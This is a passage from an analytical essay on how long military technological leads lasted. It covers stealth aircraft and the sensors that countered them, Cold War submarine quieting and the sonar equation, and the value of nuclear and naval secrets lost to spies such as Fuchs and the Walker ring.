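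Such a design could be a partial match or a different choice, depending on why its builders accepted the larger radar echoes. Gilli and Gilli suggest in The Diplomat that Russia may have intended the Su-57 to fight at close quarters and avoid long-range combat, where American fighters have the advantage, which would make it a different choice. They read the J-20 as an attempt to beat the United States at long-range combat, since it had no cannon and its engines were too weak for close combat. The J-20 also has canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which make it less stealthy. They think China may have needed them because its flight-control software could not handle a stealthier shape.

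China's later designs fit that reading. The J-36 and J-50 have no tails, and RUSI sees both as clear attempts at stealth against a wide range of radar frequencies. China evidently wanted more stealth than the J-20 provides, but this does not prove that it was unable to build a stealthier fighter in 2011.

The J-20 is therefore best counted as a partial match. It ended the American monopoly and may equal American fighters in some missions near China, but no public evidence shows that it is as stealthy as they are from every direction. Flying deep into defended territory, as the B-2 is meant to do, requires stealth from every direction, and no aircraft in Chinese service is known to be capable of it.

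## Being countered without being copied: sensors against stealth aircraft

China fielded its first stealth aircraft 33 years after the United States did, but Yugoslavia shot down an American one less than 16 years after the United States first fielded them, using a missile system that dated from 1961.

A countermeasure often costs far less than a copy. To build a stealth aircraft, a country has to master the shape, the coatings and the joints, while a defender only has to find the aircraft and hit it. Once enough defenders can do that, the lead is worth little, even if nobody else can build the aircraft.

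### From detection to a hit

A radar that can detect a stealth aircraft may be no use for shooting at it. Detection only shows that something is there. Tracking requires measuring the aircraft's position often and accurately enough to predict where it will be. Guiding a missile requires even more precision, because most anti-aircraft warheads must burst within some tens of metres of the target.

Radars that use longer waves generally locate aircraft less accurately, because their beams are wider. A radar beam spreads by an angle, in radians, of roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With waves 2 metres long and an antenna 10 metres across, the angle is 0.2 radians, so the beam is 10 km wide at a distance of 50 km. Waves of 3 cm and a 1.5-metre dish give a beam 1 km wide at the same distance. By comparing echoes across the beam, a radar can locate the target to within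 perhaps a tenth of the beam's width, which is about 1 km for the long waves and 100 metres for the short ones. At 13 km the errors shrink to about 260 and 26 metres, and only the short-wave radar is accurate enough to guide a missile. Designers of stealth aircraft therefore concentrated on defeating short-wave radar.

### The F-117 lost over Serbia

On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air war over Kosovo, Lieutenant Colonel Dale Zelko, flying an F-117, bombed a target near Belgrade and turned back towards Italy. According to The National Interest's *How America's F-117 Stealth Fighter Was Blown Out of the Sky*, a Serbian battery under Colonel Zoltan Dani fired two missiles at the aircraft near the village of Budanovci. Zelko ejected and American forces rescued him.

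The battery used the S-125 missile system, known in NATO as the SA-3, which came out of the heavy Soviet investment in air defence. Its P-18 radar searched the sky using waves about 2 metres long, and its SNR-125 radar guided the missiles using waves of a few centimetres. Dani's crew anticipated the F-117's route and switched on the guidance radar for only about 20 seconds at a time, because American aircraft carried missiles that homed in on radar transmissions.

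Sergeant Dragan Matić, who fired the missiles, said the aircraft was first detected at 50 to 60 km. The P-18 radar presumably made that detection. The crew fired when the aircraft was about 13 km away. An F-117 flies about 15 km a minute, so they had nearly three minutes to prepare if it was heading straight for them. The S-125 can reach roughly twice that launch distance, so stealth may well have reduced the range at which the battery could fire, but the crew may also have waited for a better shot.

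American habits made the crew's task easier. A US Air Force history published by Edwards Air Force Base confirms that the Serbs combined a long-wave radar with knowledge of NATO's flight paths and transmitted in short bursts. The Aviationist's *25 Years Ago Today* (2024) adds that spies watched aircraft take off from Italian bases and that others near the Serbian border reported incoming raids. A popular account, *When a Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk Was Downed*, says that bad weather had grounded the Prowlers, which usually jammed Serbian radars. The F-117s flew their usual route anyway, and a source in Italy had told the Serbs that the planes had no escort.

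The American history supports the main outline, but the detection range and exact timing rest on the crew's later accounts. So does Dani's claim, in a 2007 interview, that his men spotted the aircraft when its bomb-bay doors opened and enlarged its radar echo. Open doors could explain the first detection, but they don't explain the hit well, because the F-117 had already dropped its bombs and was flying home.

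A single loss proves that an old system in skilled hands can shoot down a stealth aircraft, but it gives very little evidence of how often this will happen. If F-117s had flown 1,000 sorties in the war, to take an illustrative figure, standard statistics for rare events would put the true loss rate between one in about 180 sorties and one in about 40,000. That range assumes that every sortie carried the same risk, but an unescorted flight along a familiar route was more dangerous than most.

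The Aviationist also reports that Serbian defences damaged another F-117, and that Dani's brigade shot down an F-16, which is not stealthy, on 2 May. One loss of each type does not show that they were equally vulnerable, because that depends on how many sorties each flew and how well defended its targets were.

### Sensors that get round stealth

Long-wave radar makes the aircraft's shape matter less. A tilted surface reflects like a mirror only if it is many wavelengths across. A tail fin a few metres high is about the same size as a 2-metre wave. The wave sets up currents across the whole fin, which then radiates in many directions, almost regardless of its tilt. Coatings help little, since the simplest absorbing layer has to be a quarter of a wavelength thick, or half a metre for a 2-metre wave. Large flying wings without tails are harder for long-wave radar to detect. The radar also tracks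 aircraft only coarsely, because its beam is wide. A wider antenna narrows the beam, but it is harder to move and easier to bomb.

Defenders can also place receivers away from the transmitter. Stealth shaping mostly deflects the radar wave instead of absorbing it, so a receiver elsewhere may catch what the radar's own antenna misses. The transmitter can even be a television or radio mast, so the defender doesn't have to emit a radar signal that would reveal its position. But each pair of transmitter and receiver measures only the total length of the signal's path. If the signal takes 0.4 milliseconds to travel from mast to aircraft to receiver, the path is 120 km long, and the aircraft could be anywhere on an ellipse (in three dimensions, an ellipsoid) with the mast and receiver as its foci. The defender needs several pairs with precisely matched clocks to find where the ellipses cross. The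 strongest reflections also leave the aircraft in narrow beams, and a receiver has to be in the right place to catch one.

Infrared sensors detect heat from the engines and from air rubbing against the skin, which a small radar cross-section does not hide. They transmit nothing, so a pilot may not know that one is tracking the aircraft. Newdick and Altman (2026), in *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire*, point out that radar jamming does not affect infrared-guided missiles unless the defenders use a radar to find the target. The F-22 and F-35 can at least warn their pilots of an approaching missile, which older American fighters cannot. But infrared sensors have a short range, because cloud blocks infrared and air absorbs it. They also cover only a small part of the sky at a time, and a single sensor measures direction but not distance.

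Since each sensor lacks something another can supply, defenders try to connect them. In the earlier example, the long-wave beam covered about 12 degrees. A radar with a one-degree beam, pointed at that sector, has 12 positions to check instead of 360 around the horizon, and can spend 30 times as long on each. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the energy a radar puts on its target, just as it does with cross-section, so in principle this multiplies the range by about 2.3, from 40 km to about 94 km, for example. The actual gain is smaller because a fast aircraft moves during the longer look. A coarse track may also be enough to send a missile into the right area, where a seeker in its nose takes over. This all depends on communications that an attacker can jam, hack or bomb, and on crews who have practised working together.

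### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran for twelve days in June 2025 without losing a crewed aircraft, according to Foreign Affairs (2025). Defense Daily's *The Lessons Israel's Success in Iran Demonstrate for U.S. Defense Planners* treats the campaign as proof of the case for stealthy fighters. But it also reports that Israel had 42 F-35s and about 350 F-15s and F-16s, so only about one fighter in nine was stealthy, and Israel lost none of the others either.

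Iran's weaknesses explain much of this. Layton (2026), published by the Australian air force, describes Iran's missile batteries as often semi-fixed and poorly networked, with crews who had little skill in avoiding attack. Most of Israel's effort to win control of the air went into suppressing air defences, by destroying them or frightening their crews into switching them off. Medium-altitude drones are slow and easy to see on radar, yet by the end of the campaign Israel was flying them over Iran every day, as Justin Bronk of RUSI told the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2025).

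On 22 June 2025 seven American B-2s dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran's missile systems apparently "did not see us". The bombers had other protection too, according to the transcript of his remarks, Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Other B-2s flew west over the Pacific as decoys. More than 125 aircraft took part in the mission, and some of the fighters fired preemptively at possible missile sites. Caine also acknowledged that the United States had benefited from Israel's strikes over the previous week and a half.

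The fighters that flew ahead of the bombers included older types without stealth, and Caine knew of no shots at any part of the force. Iran's apparent failure to fire therefore cannot be attributed to the B-2's small radar echo alone, and surprise and the suppression of its air defenses would also explain it.

The next campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, was far larger. *Fury from the Skies*, a study from the French Institute of International Relations, counts nearly 19,000 American and Israeli sorties over 40 days. The Cipher Brief's *Iran Exposed a New Reality for U.S. Air Power* says that Iran's air defences fell in four days, after cyberattacks and jamming blinded them and stealth bombers and long-range missiles struck their radars. Laird (2026), in *Air and Missile Defense, Precision Strike, and the Indo-Pacific*, reports that Bronk was less impressed, because he thought Israel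 had already dismantled the network in 2024 and 2025 and left little of it for American forces to face.

Even so, on 19 March ground fire hit an American F-35A over Iran. The pilot suffered shrapnel wounds and made an emergency landing at a base in the region. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Pilot Suffered Shrapnel Wounds after F-35 Hit Over Iran* says the weapon was most likely a surface-to-air missile, given how high F-35s usually fly. Iran released infrared footage of what it said was the strike. Nobody has confirmed the video is genuine, but it would fit Iran's known use of heat-seeking systems. The Pentagon's inspector general later attributed the damage to enemy fire, according to a report from Taiwan, *五角大廈證實美軍 F-35 匿蹤戰機在伊朗上空遭敵火受損* (林, 2026).

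The jet landed, but some writers still count the incident as the first shooting down of a modern stealth fighter. *史上頭一次五代機被擊落?* (李, 2026) repeats this claim from a Chinese military column, which bases it on a US Congressional Budget Office table of equipment losses that includes one F-35A. The jet may be listed only because the Air Force does not expect to repair it.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October 2026. The F-35A is the only stealth aircraft on the list, which has no B-2 or F-22. It includes 45 MQ-9 drones, an F-15E destroyed over Iran and an A-10 that crashed after being hit by enemy fire. Much of the rest has nothing to do with stealth. Friendly fire brought down three F-15Es, and Iranian strikes damaged aircraft on the ground.

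These numbers are hard to turn into loss rates, partly because different aircraft flew different missions. In March, FlightGlobal reported that F-35s and B-2s were operating deep inside Iran while A-10s and Apache helicopters stayed along the southern coast, where the danger was lower. The greater danger makes the stealth aircraft's record look worse than it would if every type had flown the same missions.

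Stealth and suppression are also hard to separate, since stealth aircraft did some of the suppressing. Most of the Iranian record is a weak test of stealth against working radars, because few Iranian radars were working. The damaged F-35 is better evidence about heat-seeking missiles. Suppression works best against large radars that transmit, and much less well against a small launcher that transmits nothing and can hide under a bridge. Ifri concludes that the attackers controlled the air only at certain altitudes and only while they kept up the suppression. Short-range and infrared systems continued to threaten anything flying low.

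### Whether stealth is wearing out

*Air Warfare in the 2026 Iran War* calls the tracking of the F-35 the most important disclosure of the campaign and argues that the margin stealth provides is shrinking as sensors spread. There is good reason to expect this, since an air force keeps an aircraft for decades and can do little to change its shape, while defenders can replace their computers and sensors every few years. Even before the Iran war, in 2025, an F-35 had to manoeuvre to avoid a missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni movement with improvised air defences, according to an American official cited by Newdick and Altman.

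American officials drew the opposite lesson. Major General Brian Laidlaw told a conference in September 2026 that the F-35 had proved itself in combat (Ceder, 2026, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*). He was defending his own service's aircraft, three months after government auditors reported a 25 percent readiness rate for the whole F-35 fleet. Most of the evidence he and a colleague gave was about maintenance and versatility, which have little bearing on whether enemy radars can detect the jet.

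The physics is stronger evidence for stealth than the testimonials are. The fourth-root rule also limits the defender, because a radar's detection range grows only with the fourth root of its sensitivity. If a radar detects an ordinary fighter at 400 km and a stealthy one at 40 km, making it ten times as sensitive extends its range against the stealthy aircraft to only 71 km. Getting back to 400 km would require making it ten thousand times as sensitive. An aircraft flying 15 km a minute covers 400 km in about 27 minutes and 40 km in less than three. Defenders facing the stealthy aircraft have only those three minutes to detect it, confirm what it is, track it and get a missile to it. If it carries a weapon with a range of 60 km, it can attack the radar without coming within the 40 km at which the radar would detect it.

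This helps an aircraft less if it has to fly almost directly over its target, as the B-2s did in 2025 to drop their very heavy bombs. That is one reason they needed such a large escort.

On this evidence, stealth has lost value at short range and low altitude, where heat-seeking missiles and good spotters can make up for a poor radar picture. It still appears to give an attacker a large advantage against radar-guided missiles at long range, and China's newest tailless designs suggest that China thinks so too. In 27 years, defenders are publicly known to have shot down one American stealth aircraft and damaged two. But none of the three was flying against an intact network of modern Russian or Chinese sensors, the kind of defence most likely to connect long-wave radars, scattered receivers and infrared sensors well enough to guide a missile.

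## Acoustic advantage: how American submarines stayed quieter

From about 1960 to 1980, American submarines could usually hear Soviet ones well before Soviet crews could hear them. The gap then narrowed quickly. By the mid-1980s the best Soviet attack submarine was about as quiet as most of the American fleet, although most other Soviet submarines were still louder.

Quietness was only part of this acoustic advantage. A navy can also gain one with better sonar, a larger set of underwater microphones (hydrophones) or a crew that knows which tones to listen for. The sea also affects what a navy can hear, because a boundary between layers of water, often tens to hundreds of feet down, reflects most of the sound that meets it at a shallow angle. A ship on the surface may therefore miss a submarine below the boundary that another submarine, also below it, would hear from far away.

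### The passive sonar equation

Sonar engineers measure sound in decibels, a scale on which 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power and 20 decibels a factor of a hundred. A passive sonar detects a target when

SL − TL − (NL − AG) ≥ DT

SL is the source level, the strength of the target's radiated noise one metre away. TL is the transmission loss, or how much the sound weakens on its way to the listener. NL is the background noise at the listener, including noise from the listener's own vessel. AG is the array gain, or how much of that noise a hydrophone array rejects by listening in one direction. DT is the detection threshold, or how far the signal must exceed the remaining noise for an operator or a computer to detect it.

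If sound spreads equally in all directions, the loss at a distance of R metres is 20 log₁₀ R. The greatest detection range is then

R_max = 10^((SL − NL + AG − DT)/20)

Suppose a submarine has a source level of 140 decibels, the background noise is 70, the array gain is 15 and the threshold is 5. The sum is 80, and the detection range is 10⁴ metres, or 10 km. For a submarine 20 decibels quieter, the sum is 60 and the range is 1 km.

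If those two submarines meet and carry the same sonar, the quieter one hears the other at 10 km but isn't heard until 1 km. The louder boat's machinery probably also interferes with its own sonar. If that raises its background noise by 10 decibels, its detection range drops from 1 km to about 300 metres. If two boats are equally quiet, the one whose sonar array has 6 decibels more gain hears about twice as far.

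Quieting a submarine also shortens detection range more than an equal reduction in an aircraft's radar echo does, because the submarine's noise travels only one way, while a radar signal must travel out and back. Cutting the echo to a hundredth shortens a radar's range by a factor of about 3.2, but cutting the noise to a hundredth shortens a passive sonar's range by a factor of ten.

Over long distances, the sea surface, the seabed and the deep sound channel keep sound from spreading up and down. It then spreads outward more like a widening ring and loses only 10 decibels with each tenfold increase in distance. This lets hydrophones detect a submarine across an ocean, but it also means that quieting the submarine greatly reduces the range at which they can detect it. If sound spread purely as a ring, making a submarine 20 decibels quieter would cut that range by a factor of 100, for example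 from 1,000 km to 10 km.

Sonar filters favour steady tones because the background noise a filter lets through is proportional to its width. Narrowing the filter from 1,000 hertz to 1 hertz removes 30 decibels of noise and leaves a steady tone intact. Narrowing it does not make broadband noise from a submarine easier to detect, because the filter removes the same proportion of signal and background. A designer who eliminates the tones therefore forces the enemy to listen for the broadband noise, usually at much shorter range.

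### Taking the noise out

The flexible raft under Thresher's machinery worked like a car's suspension. Suppose a raft and its mounts naturally bounce six times a second, and a pump on the raft vibrates 60 times a second. In simple theory, only about 1 percent of the pump's vibrating force reaches the hull, a reduction of 40 decibels. Real rafts do worse because pipes and the propeller shaft carry vibration past the mounts. Some of those pipes carry cooling seawater, which enters at great pressure, and Cote counts flexible piping that could withstand it among the hardest engineering problems.

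USS Tullibee, which entered service at about the same time, had no reduction gears, which produced some of the loudest tones on earlier nuclear boats. Its turbines instead generated electricity for a motor that drove the propeller. But Tullibee could barely reach 20 knots. The navy preferred a faster submarine that could do several jobs, so it based its later classes on Thresher.

The propeller needed different remedies. Fins and other projections on the hull leave patches of slower water behind them. A straight blade enters such a patch along its whole length at once and produces a pulse of force, which every following blade repeats. A blade that curves backwards enters the patch gradually, so the pulses and the tone they produce are weaker. On some newer submarines, a ring-shaped duct surrounds the blades. It can slow the water there and raise its pressure, so the submarine can go faster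 before noisy bubbles form.

The American navy made its submarines quieter gradually, without relying on one great invention. In 1965 Robert Morse, the navy's assistant secretary for research, told Congress that the American advantage came from looking at every piece of machinery, how it was mounted and how it connected to the sea outside, and he described the work as a long series of small steps.

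### SOSUS, the listening network

The US Navy could check those steps with SOSUS, the Sound Surveillance System, a network of hydrophones on seabed cables. It installed a test array in the Bahamas in 1951 and had arrays along both American coasts and off Hawaii by 1958. It later added stations near the narrow waters that Soviet submarines had to cross to reach the open ocean. Each original array had 40 hydrophones along 1,000 feet of cable. Combining the signals from 40 hydrophones gives a gain of 16 decibels in ideal conditions. Equipment on shore searched the combined signal for tones.

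In 1961 SOSUS followed the American missile submarine USS George Washington across the Atlantic. In July 1962 an array off Barbados picked up a Soviet nuclear submarine roughly 6,000 km away, in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

American designers tried to build submarines that SOSUS, the navy's underwater listening network, could not detect. During Thresher's early trials they discovered a tone from the turning propeller blades, and the network later picked up noise from worn machinery on boats already in service. The navy's listeners and its submarine builders were competing with each other. Cote argues that this competition kept American submarines ahead, because Soviet designers gave much less thought to how an enemy would hunt their boats.

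*Red Perimeter Defeated* (Haas, 2020), a history of the naval competition up to 1981, gives a less favorable account of the network's first decade. SOSUS did not detect any Soviet submarine until 1962. That October, four Soviet diesel submarines on their way to Cuba reached the western Atlantic before American forces tracked them. Diesel submarines were hard to follow because they were loud only while running their engines.

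Even a good detection might narrow the search only to 3,000 square nautical miles, or about 10,000 square kilometres. An aircraft had to get there within a few hours and find the submarine again with its own sensors. Haas also reports that SOSUS recorded close to 470,000 detections in 1968. Analysts classified only 4,755 of them as submarines, and about 600 of those as confirmed Soviet boats. The network was still a great help, but the navy had to do a lot of searching itself.

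### Twenty years of clear superiority

The navy gave up more speed to keep its submarines quiet. The 37 submarines of the Sturgeon class, built between 1967 and 1975, were about two knots slower than Thresher's class and up to seven knots slower than the Skipjack class of the late 1950s. They were also larger, which left room for more quieting and better sonar. Some tested towed arrays, long lines of hydrophones that trail behind the submarine, away from its noise.

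The Soviet Union built 55 first-generation nuclear submarines between 1958 and 1968. Each had two fast-turning propellers and a double hull that was noisy at speed. The second generation appeared in 1968 and was still easy to detect. Cote writes that by some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s. American crews could follow Soviet submarines without being noticed, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1978, for example, a Sturgeon-class boat trailed a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine in the Atlantic.

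Hearing an opponent first is less useful without a weapon that can catch it. A torpedo needs to be about 50 percent faster than its target, which limited the 26-knot Mark 37 to targets moving at about 17 knots. A former commander of USS Skipjack told Haas that the Mark 37 had never hit anything faster than 17.5 knots, when some Soviet nuclear submarines could approach 30. Until the much faster Mark 48 arrived in 1972, American crews had to get into an unusually good firing position or use a nuclear weapon. Cote thinks their acoustic advantage made such positions fairly easy to reach. Haas worries more about the danger of getting so close, though he agrees that the American advantage remained substantial. For the first dozen years, then, American submarines probably had a larger lead in detection than in fighting ability.

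Before it had a quiet submarine, the Soviet navy also found a way to make American listening less useful. The Delta class, in service from 1973, carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. These submarines did not have to cross the SOSUS barriers, and Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect them. In response, the United States planned to send its own attack submarines into those waters, where they would rely heavily on their acoustic advantage because they would be alone among enemy forces.

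### Victor III and Akula

The Victor III, which entered service in the late 1970s, was the first Soviet submarine to surprise the US Navy with its quietness. Secrets from the Walker spy ring had shown Soviet leaders how easily the Americans could track their boats. Admiral James Watkins, head of the US Navy, testified in 1984 that the Victor III was quieter than expected, but that towed arrays covering the lowest frequencies had been effective against it "every time". Cote infers that Soviet engineers had dealt with much of the machinery noise but not yet with the tones from the propeller.

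The Akula class, which followed in 1984, had better propellers, which Soviet yards could make with the help of imported machine tools. Its tones were so weak that at long range they no longer stood out from its broadband noise. The Akula's broadband noise was about as loud as that of the Sturgeon class and the early boats of its successor, the Los Angeles class, but the latest Los Angeles-class boats were quieter. The Akula could also evade SOSUS. When Akulas began patrolling within missile range of the United States, one American officer recalled, "the entire Navy" had to deploy to find and keep contact with a single submarine.

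The dates allow a rough estimate of how far behind the Soviet Union was at each stage.

| Stage | American submarines | Soviet submarines | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery on rafts | Thresher, 1961 | Victor II, 1972 | 11 years |
| About as quiet as Thresher's class | 1961 | Victor III, 1978–79 | 17–18 years |
| About as quiet as the Sturgeon class | 1967 | Akula, 1984 | 17 years |
| About as quiet as the early Los Angeles class | 1976 | Akula, 1984 | 8 years |

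Haas and Cote disagree about when the Soviet navy adopted the raft. Cote infers from public testimony that it probably did so only with the Victor III, which would make the lag about 17 years. Haas, drawing on later studies of Soviet designs, finds the raft on the earlier Victor II. If Haas is right, Soviet engineers had the basic technique years before they had a submarine as quiet as Thresher's class. Haas judges that the Victor III matched Thresher's class but not the Sturgeons.

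"About as quiet" is imprecise, because a submarine that is almost silent at five knots may be loud at 20. The Seawolf class, the American answer to Akula, was meant to search at much higher speed without being detected, an ability that a low-speed comparison would miss. The table also compares only the best submarines. Most Soviet boats of the 1980s were older types, and the Soviet missile submarines were noisier than Akula.

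Even so, American officers expected the lead to end. In 1986 Admiral Kinnard McKee, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, predicted that submarines on both sides would become so quiet that hunting them would be "blind man's bluff". In the sonar example, if both boats have a source level of 120 decibels, each crew can detect the other boat at 1 km, but if both fall to 110, the distance is about 300 metres. At parity neither crew gets much warning, and better sonar can recover only part of the lost range. The Soviet Union collapsed before it could build a large fleet of submarines as quiet as Akula.

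### The balance in 2026

Russia continued the work slowly, mainly for lack of money. It laid down Severodvinsk, the first Yasen-class submarine, in 1993 and put it into service in 2014. Western navies regard the Yasen class as Russia's quietest attack submarines. Neither Russia nor the United States publishes how much noise its submarines radiate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Yasen class is as quiet as current American boats. The US fleet has 22 Virginia-class submarines, according to *White House Tech Strategy Lists Navy Submarines As Top Priority* (Gertz, 2026), far more than Russia has of the Yasen class. Gertz also reports that American submarines are still generally considered the quietest in the world.

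China is improving faster, but public evidence about how noisy its submarines are is old. A report covered by Breaking Defense describes China's Type 093 attack submarines and Type 094 missile submarines as noisy and easy to track. The report relies on a 2009 US Navy estimate that compared Chinese boats with late Cold War Soviet designs, so it doesn't account for submarines launched since 2022.

Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, the US Navy's intelligence chief, told a congressional commission in March 2026 that China had launched at least six of an expected eight submarines of a new type, the Shang III, which have ducted propellers to reduce noise (*Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*, 2026). The Type 095 and Type 096, which he expects to enter service from the late 2020s, should be quieter still. He gave no noise levels. The ducts are evidence that Chinese designers are working on propeller noise,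 but little evidence of how well they have quieted the pumps and turbines inside.

Vice Admiral Richard Seif, the commander of the US submarine force, testified at the same hearing. New Kerala's *US Navy Warns China Closing Undersea Gap, Threatening Pacific Edge* reports his warning that even small Chinese improvements in quieting, sensors and weapons could shift the balance in contested waters. Seif and Brookes were both arguing for more investment, but the sonar equation supports the point about quieting. With spherical spreading, every 6-decibel cut in a Chinese submarine's noise halves the distance at which an American crew can hear it.

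China is also doing what the Soviet Union did in the 1970s, fielding submarine-launched missiles with enough range to be fired from protected waters near home. Its newest such missile in service can reach parts of the United States from those waters, so its missile submarines need not pass American listening posts to threaten American territory. The Type 096 submarine is to carry a missile that can reach much more of the country from the same waters.

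### Claims that the sea will become transparent

New ways of detecting submarines could also threaten the American lead. *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, warns that these methods do not depend on a submarine's noise and could make crewed submarines much riskier to operate. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) asks whether science will make the oceans transparent by the 2050s, when the next generation of missile submarines will be at sea. Its subtitle suggests that protecting these submarines from detection may be impossible.

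Physics limits the range of the non-acoustic methods. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A magnetic sensor a thousand times more sensitive would detect the hull only ten times as far away, for example at 5 km instead of 500 metres. Seawater absorbs even blue-green laser light within a few hundred metres.

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) reviews quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and artificial intelligence. Sanchez finds only one real improvement, the use of AI to process passive sonar signals, and expects it to be gradual. Better processing lowers the detection threshold in the sonar equation. A gain of 3 decibels would extend a sonar's range by about 40 percent and double the area it covers. That would be useful but far from enough to make an ocean transparent. Sanchez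 concludes that missile submarines are very unlikely to become vulnerable in the coming decades.

That conclusion is less reassuring for attack submarines, which may have to operate close to China. Defense One (2020) argued that Cold War advances in undersea detection had benefited only the United States, because no other country was pursuing them. China now is. Brookes describes a Chinese network of seabed sonar arrays, buoys and underwater drones meant to watch important passages, such as those in the South China Sea. *See-through seas* reports that the United States has newer seabed arrays of its own in the Atlantic and Pacific.

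A country needs far more sensors to find a quiet submarine in the open ocean than in a strait. If each sensor can detect the submarine from 1 km away, a line of 50 would cover a strait 100 km wide, but an open-ocean patrol area of a million square kilometres would need more than 300,000. Making the submarine 6 decibels quieter would double the number needed in the strait and quadruple the number needed in the open ocean.

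## Secrecy: what was hidden and what leaks were worth

A state can hide that a weapons programme exists, so that rivals neither start their own nor prepare a defence. It can hide the method, meaning the designs, materials and calculations that make a weapon work. It can also hide a rival's vulnerability, so that the rival sees no urgent reason to correct it. For much of the Cold War, the United States kept quiet about the fact that its crews were following Soviet submarines without the Soviet crews knowing. Leaks allow a rough test of what each kind of secrecy was worth.

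### Born secret, and officially nonexistent

Most American government information becomes secret only when an official decides that releasing it would harm national security, but nuclear information needs no such decision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covered everything about making atomic weapons and producing their fuel unless the government chose to release it, and the 1954 Act kept this principle. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the government has applied the rule even to ideas that private citizens work out for themselves.

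The 1946 Act cut even Britain off from American help, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Yet the American government had already published an official history of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. Dennis points out that the report covered the uranium bomb at some length but revealed little about the plutonium bomb. The chemistry and machining of plutonium were among the project's real secrets.

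In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information. By then five countries had tested hydrogen bombs.

The Air Force protected the F-117 differently, running it as an unacknowledged special access programme. Officials would not admit that it existed, and staff needed permission for that specific programme, whatever clearance they held. The jets flew only at night from a remote base in Nevada. When one crashed in California in 1986, armed guards sealed off the site and the Air Force refused to say what had come down. It acknowledged the aircraft in November 1988 and released a single blurred photograph.

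Outsiders knew to look for stealth aircraft because Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had announced in August 1980 that the United States could make planes that radar would struggle to detect. By 1986 a model company was selling a kit of an imaginary stealth fighter, with smooth curves where the real one had flat panels.

For 33 years the United States was the only country with stealth aircraft in service, but officials denied the F-117's existence for only the first five, after which the Air Force showed it publicly. The atomic bomb's existence stayed secret for an even shorter time, because the United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. Everyone who started a bomb project after that knew a bomb would work.

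Secrecy can itself reveal a programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### Klaus Fuchs and the price of a bomb design

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 and passed what he learned to Soviet intelligence. Most scientists there knew only their own part of the work, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, drew Fuchs into discussions on all of it, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the principle of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. He also gave enough detail for Soviet scientists to build a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

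Estimates of the time Fuchs's spying saved the Soviet bomb project are close together. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated one to two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Flerov, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, told an interviewer decades later that it was one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The agreement between Dean and Flerov is some evidence for their figure, since Dean was describing a disaster while Flerov was defending the work of Soviet scientists, but nobody could observe a Soviet project without Fuchs. On these estimates, perfect secrecy at Los Alamos would have extended the American monopoly from four years to between four and a half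 and six.

The saving was small because a bomb needs plutonium as well as a design. Flerov stressed that the reactors, the plutonium and the conventional explosives all had to come from Soviet factories. The first Soviet production reactor started up in June 1948, only 14 months before the test. A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. The Soviet reactor was designed for 100 megawatts, so at full power it needed about two months to make the six kilograms in a bomb. Breakdowns and the work of extracting the plutonium took up much of the remaining year.

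Suppose the reactors and plutonium take four years, and the design takes three years without spies and one year with them. The spies then save no time, because the bomb can't be built until the plutonium is ready. They save a year only if the design would otherwise have taken five years. Stolen information could also speed up fuel production, and Fuchs did pass on some of his work on separating uranium isotopes, but the plants still had to be built.

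Former Soviet intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that their information had made the Soviet bomb possible. The scientists who built it were furious and published the secret record. They agreed that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing approaches that would have failed, but it had left many questions they had to answer themselves. In 1949 they used the stolen American design because they knew it worked, but they also had their own design, lighter and nearly twice as powerful, which they tested in 1951.

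Dennis observes that the Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents, while Britain had Fuchs himself, who returned there in 1946 and worked on nuclear research until his arrest. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Because Britain started later and spent far less, the comparison does not show that documents are more useful than people, but it does suggest that money and industry mattered more than access to the design. Dennis makes a similar point about Pakistan, which reportedly received Chinese blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but seems to have progressed little faster as a result.

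### The Walker ring and a secret about weakness

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer at the Atlantic submarine force's headquarters, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. He later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) lists war plans, operational orders and technical manuals among the material they sold. The most valuable items were the settings for American cipher machines.

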